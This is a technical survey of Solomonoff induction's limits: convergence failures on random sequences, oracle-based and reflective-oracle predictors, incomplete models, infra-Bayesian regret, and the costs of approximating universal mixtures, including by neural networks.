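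This one-sided knowledge is enough to define a misleading hypothesis. Suppose a fair coin is flipped forever and the flips are read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Let ν(x) be the probability that the digits begin with x and the number is below α. A program can approximate ν from below by computing this probability with its rising approximations of α in place of α.

To see how ν predicts α's digits, suppose α is 0.65, or 0.101001… in binary. The numbers below 0.65 that begin with a 0 fill an interval of length 0.5, and those that begin with a 1 fill one of length 0.15. So ν gives the first digit, a 1, a probability of 0.15/0.65, or 23%. The second digit must then be 0, because 0.11 in binary is 0.75, so ν gives it probability 1. The third digit is a 1, and ν gives it probability 1/6. Throughout α's expansion, ν gives each 0 probability 1 and each 1 a probability below 1/2.

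Hutter and Muchnik then define a new predictor, M′ = (8/9)·ν + (1/9)·M. It is universal because it contains M. Suppose that α's nth digit is 0 and the next is 1. Then ν's weight on the first n digits is at least 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, and it was the same before the nth digit, since ν was certain of the 0. M's weight before that digit was at most 2⁻ⁿ⁺¹, or four times as much. M′ therefore gives the 0 a probability of at least

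(8/9) / (8/9 + 4/9) = 2/3.

Because α is random, the pair 01 begins at a quarter of all positions, so the prediction of M′ keeps differing from the coin's probability of 1/2 by at least 1/6. Over the first million digits, M′ gains about 104,000 bits or more on the coin at these positions and loses them again at others. Normalisation doesn't help, because it never lowers a conditional probability.

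M′ consists mostly of ν, but a second proof shows that mixing in a tiny share of another semimeasure can be enough to prevent convergence. This semimeasure, q, gives the first n digits of α a weight that keeps switching between 2⁻ⁿ and half that amount. If M's predictions converge to 1/2 on α, the ratio of M's weight to 2⁻ⁿ eventually barely changes from one step to the next. Mixing any fixed share of q into M makes this ratio keep fluctuating. So either M or the new mixture fails to converge on α, but the proof does not determine which.

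### How far the failure extends

No choice of universal machine avoids the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that every mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with any lower semicomputable weights, fails to converge on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. By the representation theorem mentioned at the start, this result covers M under both of its definitions.

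The first step is to prove that the sum of M's two probabilities does not tend to 1 on α. The mixture contains a semimeasure that copies M but gives no weight to strings with a 1 where α's rule requires a 0. On α itself the copy always equals M, so its share of the total weight never changes. Wherever α has a 0, the copy drops the weight M gives to a 1 and does not move it to the 0. M's two probabilities therefore sum to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount at all these positions. This amount may be tiny. If the copy starts with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the fair coin with 2⁻¹⁰, the proof guarantees a shortfall of only 2⁻¹¹¹.

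A harder proof shows that M's probability for the actual bit doesn't converge to 1/2 either. Suppose it did. The mixture contains ν, which underestimates α's ones. Removing half of ν's contribution leaves another universal mixture, which eventually gives every 1 that precedes a 0 a probability above 1/2 by a fixed margin. Lattimore and Hutter use this excess to compress α. They rewrite some of its zeros as ones, in a way that lets a program recover the originals with little extra information. The rewritten sequence has noticeably more ones than zeros at infinitely many lengths. If 51% of a million digits are ones, for example, a good code saves about 290 bits. But no program can compress a random sequence by more than a constant number of bits, so the supposition is false.

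Some universal semimeasures are not mixtures of this kind, and Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether one of them converges on every random sequence.

Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends the failure of convergence that Hutter and Muchnik found, and the first of Lattimore and Hutter's arguments, from the fair coin to other computable sources whose next-bit probabilities stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. The results cannot hold for every computable source, because if a source always prints the same computable sequence, only that sequence is random for it, and M converges on it.

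### Why Solomonoff's theorem still holds

The theorem allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. The sequences on which M fails are such exceptions, because a fair coin has zero probability of producing one. They therefore don't change the bound on M's expected total squared error.

These sequences can still be Martin-Löf random because that definition uses only effective tests. No program can compute M's predictions, so checking whether they converge need not be an effective test. A program with a halting oracle can compute them. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 2011 result by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on all 2-random sequences, those that pass every test such a program can carry out. The sequence α is not 2-random, because a program with a halting oracle can compute it. A fair coin produces a 2-random sequence with probability 1.

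Saarinen considers the failures further evidence against the view that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning. The failures show that passing all effective tests is not enough to ensure convergence, but they give no reason to expect M to fail on data produced by chance.

Convergence also does not imply randomness. Hutter and Muchnik prove that for every universal semimeasure there are computable sources and non-random sequences on which the predictions converge. Suppose a coin lands 1 at step n with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√n). With probability 1, M's predictions converge to these probabilities, which tend to 1/2. But over the first million flips, predicting with the true probabilities gains about 11 bits of log-likelihood, on average, over predicting with 1/2. This gain grows without limit, so the sequence is not random for a fair coin.

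### Mixtures that do converge

Dividing the misleading hypothesis ν by its total weight gives a probability measure, but that measure is not computable, so a mixture of computable measures leaves it out. Hutter and Muchnik prove that such a mixture, with suitable weights, converges to the true probabilities on every random sequence of every computable source.

If the source is the 100th semimeasure on the list, their bound on the total error, measured in squared Hellinger distance, is of order 100⁷ · 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁴. Each extra bit of randomness deficiency doubles it. This bound is for the worst case over individual sequences, and the expected total is much smaller, of order 100, compared with order ln 100 for M.

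Hutter and Muchnik also construct a lower semicomputable version, W. Each semimeasure on the list contributes to strings of length n only after a program has confirmed that at most 1/n of its weight is missing at that length. A genuine measure passes every check. Any other semimeasure eventually fails one and gives no weight to longer strings, so it stops affecting the predictions. W converges on every random sequence, but nobody has established how quickly.

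The tradeoff is that W does not dominate all semimeasures. Neither does the mixture of computable measures. Hutter and Muchnik construct a sequence for which this mixture assigns the first n bits at most n · 2^(−√n) times the probability that M does, up to a constant factor. After a million bits, its log loss exceeds M's by at least 980 bits, up to an additive constant. Like V'yugin's sequences, this one is not random for any computable measure. The forum post *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* argues that convergence on all random sequences weakens M's claim to be the canonical choice, but notes that M has lower log loss on some sequences.

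### Predicting with the best single explanation

We can also avoid mixtures altogether. Milovanov (2020), in *Prediction and MDL for Infinite Sequences*, proposes predicting with whichever computable measure best explains the data so far. After a history x, the method chooses the measure Q with the lowest value of

3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x),

and uses Q's probabilities for the next bit. The second term is Q's log loss on the history. A standard two-part description, which specifies Q and then encodes the data with it, would count K(Q) only once.

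The larger penalty limits how complex the chosen measure can be. By dominance, Q's log loss is at least M's minus K(Q), up to a constant. Adding the penalty of 3K(Q) gives Q a score of at least M's loss plus 2K(Q), up to a constant. If the sequence is random for the true source P with deficiency D, P's score is at most M's loss plus 3K(P) + D. Q can therefore be chosen only if 2K(Q) ≤ 3K(P) + D, up to a constant. If the penalty were only K(Q), the K(Q) terms would cancel and this argument would not limit Q's complexity.

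So only finitely many measures can ever be chosen. If the sequence is not random for one of them, that measure's loss eventually exceeds M's by more than any fixed amount, so from some point on P always has a lower loss than it does. The remaining measures all converge to P on this sequence, by Vovk's theorem. The squared errors have a finite sum on every random sequence, and a finite expected sum.

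The proven bounds are exponential in the source's complexity. For a 20-bit source and a deficiency of zero, the limit on K(Q) is about 30 bits, which allows roughly a billion measures. The bound on the total squared error is then of order 2 × 10¹⁰, whereas Solomonoff's bound on M's expected total squared error for the same source is 6.9. A polynomial bound is possible if the method chooses only from a suitable list that a program can produce, such as the measures that a fixed formal system can prove to be computable.

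Relying on one explanation at a time also loses the regret bound. After a long run of zeros, the best explanation may be that zeros continue forever. This measure gives a 1 probability zero, so the log loss is infinite if a 1 then appears, whereas M's loss on any single symbol is finite.

### Universal predictors that never agree

Sterkenburg's 2018 theorem implies that two people who use M with different universal machines may disagree forever on the same data, although their total losses stay within a constant of each other. The two forecasters whose total losses are equal after every second bit show how this can happen. A forecaster that averaged their predictions would have a lower total loss than either, but it need not be lower semicomputable, so neither mixture has to contain it.

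If a computable measure produces the data, both predictors converge to its probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to each other. If a probabilistic machine may stop, the same holds for the runs in which it never does, because every universal semimeasure merges with the distribution of those runs. So a probabilistic machine has zero probability of producing an infinite sequence on which the two predictors fail to converge to each other.

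## Can a wider or looser set of hypotheses remove the problem?

Neither a wider nor a looser set of hypotheses removes the problem. A predictor that mixes more hypotheses than M can learn sources on which M fails, but it always leaves out other sources that are only slightly harder to compute. Hypotheses that describe only part of the data can be true of a source too complex to describe in full, but the guarantees then cover only the part the hypotheses describe.

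### Which classes contain their own best predictor?

Every countable class has a mixture that dominates it, but M is unusual because it also belongs to the class it dominates. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, worked out which other classes have such a member.

| Class | Does one member dominate the whole class? |
|---|---|
| Computable probability measures | No |
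| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes, M does |
| Cumulatively enumerable semimeasures | Yes |
| Limit-computable measures or semimeasures | No |

The first row restates Putnam's result. Sterkenburg observes that if we count only computable methods as possible predictors, the mixture of them all is no longer a possible predictor.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) introduced the class in the third row. Unlike monotone machines, Schmidhuber's machines can change what they have written, as long as each change makes the output larger when read as a binary fraction. They can do everything that monotone machines can, and they can also print Chaitin's Ω by computing rising approximations to it and overwriting the output with each new one. Every digit eventually becomes final. If the program for this takes 100 bits, the universal mixture for the class loses at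 most 100 bits on all the digits of Ω combined, whereas M loses about a million bits on the first million digits. The new mixture also learns the random sequence α on which M′ failed to converge, because a program can approximate α from below too.

The new mixture is not lower semicomputable, but it is limit-computable, because the weight it gives a string is the difference between two lower semicomputable numbers. M's next-symbol probabilities are also only limit-computable, so Schmidhuber concludes in *The New AI* that anyone who accepts limit-computable predictors should prefer the new mixture to M.

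### Why the diagonal argument returns

Hutter proves that a function is limit-computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any requested accuracy, so the last row of the table follows from the first.

Suppose a program prints approximations that converge to some value. We can ask the oracle whether any approximation after the thousandth differs from 0.37 by more than 0.01, because a program that searches for such an approximation halts only if it finds one. By trying other numbers and starting points, we eventually find the value to within 0.01.

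Conversely, a computation that uses the oracle reads only finitely many of its answers. We can imitate the oracle by running each program for t steps and guessing that those still running will never halt. Once t is large enough, every answer the computation needs is right, so its output settles on the correct value.

An adversary with a halting oracle can therefore compute any limit-computable predictor's probabilities and, at each step, choose a bit whose probability is not significantly above 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable with the oracle, so it is limit-computable. The predictor loses about one bit per symbol on this sequence, so it does not dominate the measure that gives the sequence probability 1. The argument applies to both Schmidhuber's mixture and M.

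Hutter notes that there is no largest class that a limit-computable predictor can dominate. We can always mix the predictor in equal parts with a limit-computable measure that it fails to dominate. The mixture is still limit-computable and dominates everything the old predictor did, plus the new measure. But another adversary can defeat the mixture in the same way.

We could instead give every machine in the mixture a halting oracle. The new mixture, M_H, dominates all limit-computable measures, and Solomonoff's theorem holds for it if we measure complexity by programs that use the oracle. Its total loss is bounded on the halting sequence, on Ω and on the sequence that an adversary builds against M. But approximating M_H's predictions to a given accuracy requires a stronger oracle, which determines whether programs with a halting oracle halt. An adversary with this stronger oracle can build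 a sequence against M_H. M_H also loses about one bit per digit on a new version of Ω, the probability that a random program with a halting oracle halts.

We can repeat this step with ever stronger oracles, but each level has only countably many programs. A fair coin is therefore almost certain to produce a sequence that no program at any of these levels can print.

### An oracle that may answer at random

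A halting oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that use the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proved that a different kind of oracle can answer questions about its own users, if it may answer some of them at random. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the version that suits sequence prediction. The oracle O receives a program T, a history h and a threshold p. T may flip coins and may itself consult O. O is reflective if it obeys two rules:

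- If T prints a 1 after h with probability above p, O answers 1.
- If T prints a 0 after h with probability above 1 − p, O answers 0.

If neither condition holds, O can answer 0, 1 or a random choice between them.

The simplest self-referential query comes from a program T that queries O on whether T prints a 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints the opposite of the bit O returns. Let q be the probability that O returns 1, so that T prints a 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, T would print a 1 with probability above 1/2, and the first rule would make q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, the second rule would make it 0. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, because T then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and neither rule applies.

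O still gives definite answers about T at every other threshold. At 0.4 it must answer 1, and at 0.6 it must answer 0. A predictor can therefore find T's probability by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1. The first answer, at 1/2, is random, but the search converges to 1/2 either way.

The same search removes semimeasure loss. Suppose a program prints 0 with probability 0.3, prints 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. O must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.7, and either answer is allowed in between. The search therefore gives 1 an average probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and we can give the rest to 0. The completed probabilities sum to 1 and are never lower than the original ones.

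### A predictor inside its own class

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, used reflective oracles to define a version of Solomonoff induction that can reason about sources as powerful as itself. Its hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, and so is the universal mixture.

To apply the diagonal argument here, suppose that a source queries O on whether this mixture gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then prints the opposite of the answer. This source is in the mixture, say with weight 2⁻⁵⁰. Whenever the mixture's probability of a 1 differs from 1/2, O's answer is definite, so the source is certain to print the less likely bit. The mixture then loses more than one bit, while a forecaster who knows the source loses nothing. But the mixture's expected excess loss over that forecaster is at most 50 bits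 in total, so the expected number of such steps is below 50. At all other steps, the mixture predicts exactly 1/2 and O may answer at random. The probabilities of O's answers must also converge to 1/2, or the excess loss would grow without limit. The source therefore behaves more and more like a fair coin, which the mixture predicts correctly.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm considers only the first k queries and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the relevant programs for k steps, rejects every table of answers that already breaks a rule, and tries to extend the surviving tables to k + 1 queries. When it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another table. At least one chain of extensions never ends, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every check. Since there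 are also only finitely many tables for each k, the algorithm's answers to any given query converge.

This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because the new class doesn't contain every limit-computable measure. If the reflective oracle O is limit-computable, an adversary with a halting oracle can compute O's answer probabilities, and from them the mixture's predictions. The adversary doesn't need to query O, so O's random answers don't prevent this.

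A program also cannot use O to obtain a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues show that a program that did so could compute the probability of O's answer about the program's own output, then do the opposite with certainty. No reflective oracle could answer that query consistently.

The new class contains every computable measure, but its definition does not guarantee that the new mixture dominates M. Leike and colleagues build the class from programs that generate each symbol separately, given the history. Without the oracle, such programs produce only some of the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

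### Predictors that predict each other

Reflective oracles are most useful when the source contains other predictors. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano explain that two deterministic players cannot both predict each other correctly, because one would always want to switch. If both consult the same reflective oracle, its random answers lead each to choose heads with probability 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

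In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other over many rounds of a game. If each player gives the others' actual strategies positive weight, which they called a grain of truth, and responds optimally to its own beliefs, play approaches an equilibrium. But a player's best response may lie outside the set of strategies that the others consider possible. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best responses to beliefs about these strategies are also in the set. But if we add the strategy that copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside it.

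Reflective oracles provide a much larger set, which contains every computable strategy. Leike and colleagues presented this in 2016 as a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which shares two of the earlier paper's three authors, states that the earlier paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution. It supplies the missing proof and extends the oracles to alphabets with more than two symbols. It also shows that in a known game repeated forever, players who respond optimally to their beliefs converge to an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

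If the players don't know the game either, responding optimally to current beliefs may not be enough, because a player may never try an action that it wrongly believes to be dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Players who do this converge to an approximate equilibrium in any unknown computable game. All these strategies are limit-computable.

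These results require everyone to use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano show that for each equilibrium of a one-round game, some reflective oracle produces it. Sharing an oracle therefore helps coordinate the players. The results don't cover an opponent who uses a different reflective oracle or a halting oracle.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the data

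We can make each hypothesis less specific instead of widening the class. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability measures, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. One example is the set of all measures under which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. The model is true if the set contains the source, even if the source is non-computable.

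Kosoy's main theorem applies to any countable list of incomplete models. It requires, for each model and each history, a closed, convex set of possible forecasts that contains the correct one. With a finite alphabet, a smallest such set always exists and consists of the conditional probabilities of the model's members after that history, together with their limits. The theorem guarantees a single forecaster for the whole list. If a model on the list is true, the distance between the forecasts and that model's set tends to zero with probability 1. If several models are true, the forecasts converge to each one's set. This holds even if an adversary chooses the source in response to the forecasts, as long as the source obeys the model.

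The distance in the theorem gives less weight to symbols further in the future, so convergence in this distance is weaker than strong merging. For the repeated bits, the forecaster's probability that the next pair will match tends to 1, as does its probability that the pair a hundred places later will match.

The forecaster works like a bookmaker who sets prices for bets on the future. Each model has gamblers who bet whenever the prices contradict it. Suppose a noisy sensor reports one of three symbols and, with probability 0.3, picks the symbol uniformly at random. Every symbol then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is observing. If the forecaster gives a symbol probability 0.04, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the symbol occurs, for an expected profit of at least 6 cents. If the forecaster repeated such errors forever, the gambler could make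 an unlimited profit. Kosoy proves that the forecaster can set prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which keeps each gambler's profit bounded.

We can see how such prices arise with a single bit. Suppose one gambler believes the next bit will certainly be 1, and buys 1 − p tickets on it at price p. Another believes a 1 has probability at most 0.7, and sells 3(p − 0.7) tickets at any price p above 0.7. At p = 0.775, the first buys 0.225 tickets and the second sells 0.225. If the bit is 1, the first gambler gains 5 cents and the second loses 5. If it is 0, the first loses 17 cents and the second gains 17, so the bookmaker breaks even either way. When many gamblers bet on whole futures, finding such prices requires a fixed-point theorem instead of simple algebra.

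Kosoy's forecaster can also learn a random pattern in which each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it with probability 90%. Whether normalised M can learn it is still an open question. The forecaster's list has to include a model of the pattern, but nobody has to mark which bits are predictable. Kosoy notes that, for forecasts of the next symbol alone, models of this type are a special case of an older method called sleeping experts, in which experts predict only at certain steps. The noisy sensor goes beyond that method because its model never specifies a full distribution for the next symbol.

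The theorem does not bound how long learning takes. It also shows only that a forecaster exists, and Kosoy leaves aside how to compute one.

Adding a model that allows every possible source would make the list cover everything, but it would not help. Every forecast is consistent with this model, so convergence to it guarantees nothing.

### Judging a hypothesis by its worst case

Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of probability distributions to choose actions. A hypothesis, or law, restricts what can happen after each action and leaves the rest open. The theory evaluates a policy by its worst-case loss, which is the expected loss if an adversary, called Murphy in the literature, knows the policy and does the worst that the law permits. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 proposal for M's missing weight uses the same criterion. A policy's regret under a law is its worst-case loss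 minus the lowest that any policy can achieve under that law.

Suppose that under one law, action A loses the agent a point with a probability that Murphy can set anywhere between 20% and 60% at each step, while action B loses a point with probability 50%. The worst-case losses are 0.6 and 0.5 points per step, so an agent that knows the law can keep its average loss to 0.5 by always choosing B. An agent that doesn't know the law can usually take the action with the lowest average loss so far and try the other one less and less often. If Murphy keeps A's losses low at first and then raises them to 0.6, the agent switches to B once A's average rises above B's, so its long-run average loss does not exceed 0.5. If Murphy leaves A at 30%, the agent keeps choosing A and does better than the law guarantees.

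The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this policy to prove that an agent can learn any countable set of laws of this kind, meaning that its regret under every law in the set tends to zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. The post also reports a more general theorem by Kosoy for laws with finitely many hidden states. The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does, which excludes irreversible mistakes. If one action leads permanently to a good outcome under one hypothesis and a bad one under another, and another action does the reverse, no policy can have low regret under both hypotheses.

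An agent with low regret can still behave foolishly on data that the laws describe poorly. The post gives the example of a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4 or 9) and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose that the agent loses three points for each 1, and that it can also take a pointless action that loses it one more point. A foolish policy takes the pointless action as long as the data match this sequence, and never afterwards.

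If the only law is that anything can happen, the foolish policy has zero regret. Murphy can print a 1 at every step, and any agent then loses at least three points per step. About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, so the foolish agent loses only (3 × 0.608) + 1, or 2.82, points per step when Murphy prints the square-free sequence. Murphy would therefore never choose that sequence, so the worst case doesn't reveal the agent's mistake.

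We can also add a law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0. The other positions make up two thirds of the sequence, so a sensible agent loses at most two points per step. The foolish policy can still lose 2.82, so its regret under this law is 0.82. Any policy that learns the larger set of laws must therefore avoid the mistake, even though no law in the set fully describes the sequence. To have the same effect, an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would have to give the whole sequence a reasonable probability.

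The protection depends on having a law that accounts for most of the agent's good luck. Laws stating that the average loss stays below some limit cannot always provide this protection, because each must specify a period for the average, and data with ever longer runs of good and bad luck would violate it for any fixed period. The post concludes that the guarantees proved so far for general environments are fairly weak, though better than those of classical learning theory.

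Choosing the policy with the lowest average regret under a prior does not fully solve this either. The post describes a data stream with Morse code messages that promise a reward for a costly action. The reward does not come, and another promise follows. Under a contrived prior, the optimal policy keeps taking the costly action for much of its run. Nobody has shown whether a prior that favours simple laws would prevent this.

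### Comparing the two strategies

| Hypotheses | Sources covered | Proven guarantee | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's machines | All that M covers, and others such as Ω | Finite expected total squared error | Limit-computable |
| Programs with a halting oracle | All limit-computable measures, and others | Finite expected total squared error | Requires a stronger oracle |
| Programs with a reflective oracle | All computable measures, and predictors that share the oracle | Finite expected total squared error | Limit-computable for some oracles |
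| Incomplete models | Any source that obeys a model on the list | Convergence to the model, with no stated rate | No algorithm given |
| Infra-Bayesian laws | Any environment that obeys a law, if the set of laws is learnable | Regret under the law tends to zero | Simple in the example above, but optimal policies are usually intractable |

The first two mixtures dominate M, so their total log loss exceeds M's by at most a constant on every sequence. The other three have no such guarantee. Kosoy's forecaster may learn a regularity that nobody has shown M to learn and still predict the rest of the sequence much worse than M does.

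## Do the guarantees survive when the predictor is only approximated?

The guarantees survive on average, but not for every source. A predictor whose log loss is close to that of the ideal mixture has almost the same average error. Its error on a particular source can be far larger, and the possible extra error doubles with each additional bit of the source's complexity. Every computable predictor also fails to ever learn some computable sources.

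### Why anything one can run is an approximation

M's predictions are only limit-computable, so approximations to them can rise and fall. Suppose that after running programs in parallel for an hour, a computer has found a weight of 0.004 for x1 and 0.001 for x0. After normalisation, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 80%. Then some slower programs print x0, which adds 0.016 to its weight, and the probability of a 1 falls to 19%. Other slow programs could reverse the prediction again, and no general method can rule this out.

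Leike and Hutter call such a procedure an anytime algorithm, because we can stop it at any time and take its current answer. They propose that any ideal predictor should at least have an anytime algorithm. M and normalised M have one, but the predictor based on M̄, which counts only the runs that never end, has none for some universal machines.

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate M's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof that adapts Putnam's argument. If such a program existed, an adversary could use it to search for a number of ones after which M gives another one a probability above 1/2. The search would always succeed, because M's predictions converge on any sequence that continues with ones forever. An approximation from below can't fall back once it has passed 1/2, so the adversary could alternate such runs of ones with single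 zeros, as in Putnam's construction.

The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would guess wrong at every zero, which contradicts the theorem for deterministic sources.

To issue a prediction, we have to stop the approximation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that the stopping rule is either computable or not. If it is not, nobody can follow it. If it is, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument yields a computable sequence on which it never does better than a coin flip. This holds even if a program increases the running time as data arrive.

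### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff induction's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute them. Defenders usually answer the first objection by pointing out that predictors based on different machines converge, and the second by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these answers undermine each other.

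The first answer works because the normalised predictors for two machines give probability zero to the same events, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies. Computable approximations may not have this property, because each gives probability zero to the computable sequence an adversary builds against it, and another may give the same sequence positive probability.

For example, suppose the first approximation is a fair coin, and the second divides its weight equally between a fair coin and the hypothesis that every bit is 0. An adversary who prints a 0 whenever the first predictor gives both bits equal probability will print zeros forever. After ten zeros, the second predictor gives another 0 a probability of 99.95%, while the first still gives it 50%. The second predictor's probability that the zeros will continue forever approaches 1, while the first's stays at 0. Neth cites a 2018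 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises this. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

Two approximations may differ because they use different universal machines or because they cut off the search for programs in different ways. Using the same machine therefore does not alone guarantee that they converge.

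Accepting only approximations that give probability zero to the same events would mean that they all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, whereas Solomonoff's method was meant to assume nothing beyond computability. A defender could say that M represents her real beliefs and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that anyone can have M as her prior, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, but he leaves open what it takes to have a particular prior.

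A subjective Bayesian can accept this result, because they take a prior to express personal assumptions and so have no reason to expect two priors to agree on all data. If both approximations dominate the true source, they still merge with it, and therefore with each other.

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for practical predictors to approach. Sterkenburg objects that this advice rules out no computable predictor, because each one approximates M on some universal machine. We can design the machine so that it runs only that predictor within the chosen limits on program length and running time. To judge an approximation, we need to fix a mixture and a measure of distance from it.

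### Networks trained on random programs

Interest in such measures grew after Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train neural networks to imitate universal prediction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), they ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output using log loss. When data come from a randomly drawn source, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the mixture of the possible sources, weighted by how often each is drawn. A network that minimised its log loss on the output of random programs would therefore predict as a universal mixture does.

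Because programs may run forever, Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each program's length, running time and output. As these limits grow, the weights of the limited mixture rise to those of M. When a program's output ended early, training counted no loss after that point, which makes normalised M the target.

Uniformly random programs rarely print anything interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that drawing programs from a different distribution preserves universality if the distribution is computable, gives every finite program positive probability and gives each infinite input probability zero. In their programming language, changing the distribution raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

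The convergence result assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the right settings. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and their experiments tested narrower claims. In one experiment, they trained networks on sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of previous symbols. For these sources, context tree weighting computes the optimal mixture's predictions. The largest Transformer and LSTM networks matched this algorithm's average regret on 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols. The LSTMs also performed well on sequences of 1,024 symbols.

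This shows that networks can match a mixture on average for fairly simple sources of the kind they were trained on. Large Transformers trained on random programs also transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks, but this transfer does not measure how far their predictions are from M's. Comparing the predictions exactly is much harder for random programs, since there are about 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits.

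*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work. According to Li and Teng, it presents training on log loss as a way of learning to compress data and stresses that extending the theory to imperfect training is an important open problem.

### What a small error can cost

Li and Teng address this problem in an October 2026 preprint for a predictor ρ that approximates ξ, a mixture of computable measures. They assume that ρ's divergence from ξ is at most η bits, so on data drawn from ξ, ρ's expected total log loss over the whole sequence exceeds ξ's by at most η bits. A predictor that loses an extra 0.0001 bits per symbol accumulates 1 bit of excess loss after 10,000 symbols, and on endless data its excess loss eventually passes any finite η.

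If the true source μ has weight w in the mixture, ρ's expected total squared error is at most

1.10 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

With universal weights, w is about 2^(−K), so the bound is of order K + η · 2^K. For K = 20 and η = 0.001, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,050. The bound on the total squared error, summed over both symbols, is then about 1,170, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture. For K = 100 and the same η, the second term is about 10²⁷. Since the squared error at a single step is at most 2, a bound of that size doesn't constrain the error on any sequence that anyone could observe.

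The penalty can be so large because only a fraction w of the mixture's data comes from μ. To prove the bound, suppose we draw a sequence x from ξ and label it "from μ" with probability w · μ(x)/ξ(x), the probability that μ produced it. The labelled sequences then have the distribution μ. If we draw sequences from ρ instead and label them by the same rule, a share r of them gets the label.

The divergence of ρ from ξ is the sum of three parts, none of them negative:

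- the divergence between the shares w and r
- w times the divergence among labelled sequences
- 1 − w times the divergence among the others

The divergence among labelled sequences is therefore at most η/w. Since the labelled sequences make up a share r of ρ, the divergence of ρ from μ is at most η/w + log₂(1/r). If r equals w, this is the expression in brackets above. A smaller r makes the logarithm larger but uses up part of η, and Li and Teng show that this trade-off increases the bound by at most a factor of about 1.58. Converting divergence into squared error multiplies this factor by ln 2, which gives 1.10.

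### Errors hidden behind a rare beginning

The large penalty can actually occur, as a construction by Li and Teng shows. Suppose μ always prints the same sequence z, and let y be a beginning of z to which the mixture ξ gives probability q. Li and Teng define ρ to match ξ everywhere except at the N steps of z that follow y, where ρ gives each symbol probability 1/2. Each change adds at most one bit of divergence when the data reach it, which happens with probability at most q for data drawn from ξ. The N changes therefore add at most N · q bits in total, so a divergence limit of η allows about η/q changes.

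When μ is the true source, the data are certain to reach all these steps. For q = 2⁻²⁰ and η = 0.001, ρ's predictions can be uninformative for 1,048 steps in a row, which adds 524 to its total squared error. If it guesses at random at those steps, it makes about 524 wrong guesses. If the source's weight is also about 2⁻²⁰, the exact mixture makes at most about 20 wrong guesses on the entire infinite sequence.

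The construction requires a beginning y whose probability q is not much larger than the source's own weight. Li and Teng find infinitely many such sources. Each prints m ones, a zero, a string of m bits chosen so that the whole beginning has complexity at least m, and then zeros forever. The number of ones gives the string's length, so no such beginning is a prefix of another. A standard coding theorem then implies that q is at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the source. By the end of y, the exact mixture places a substantial share of its weight on the true source, so the approximation fails just after most of the learning has taken place.

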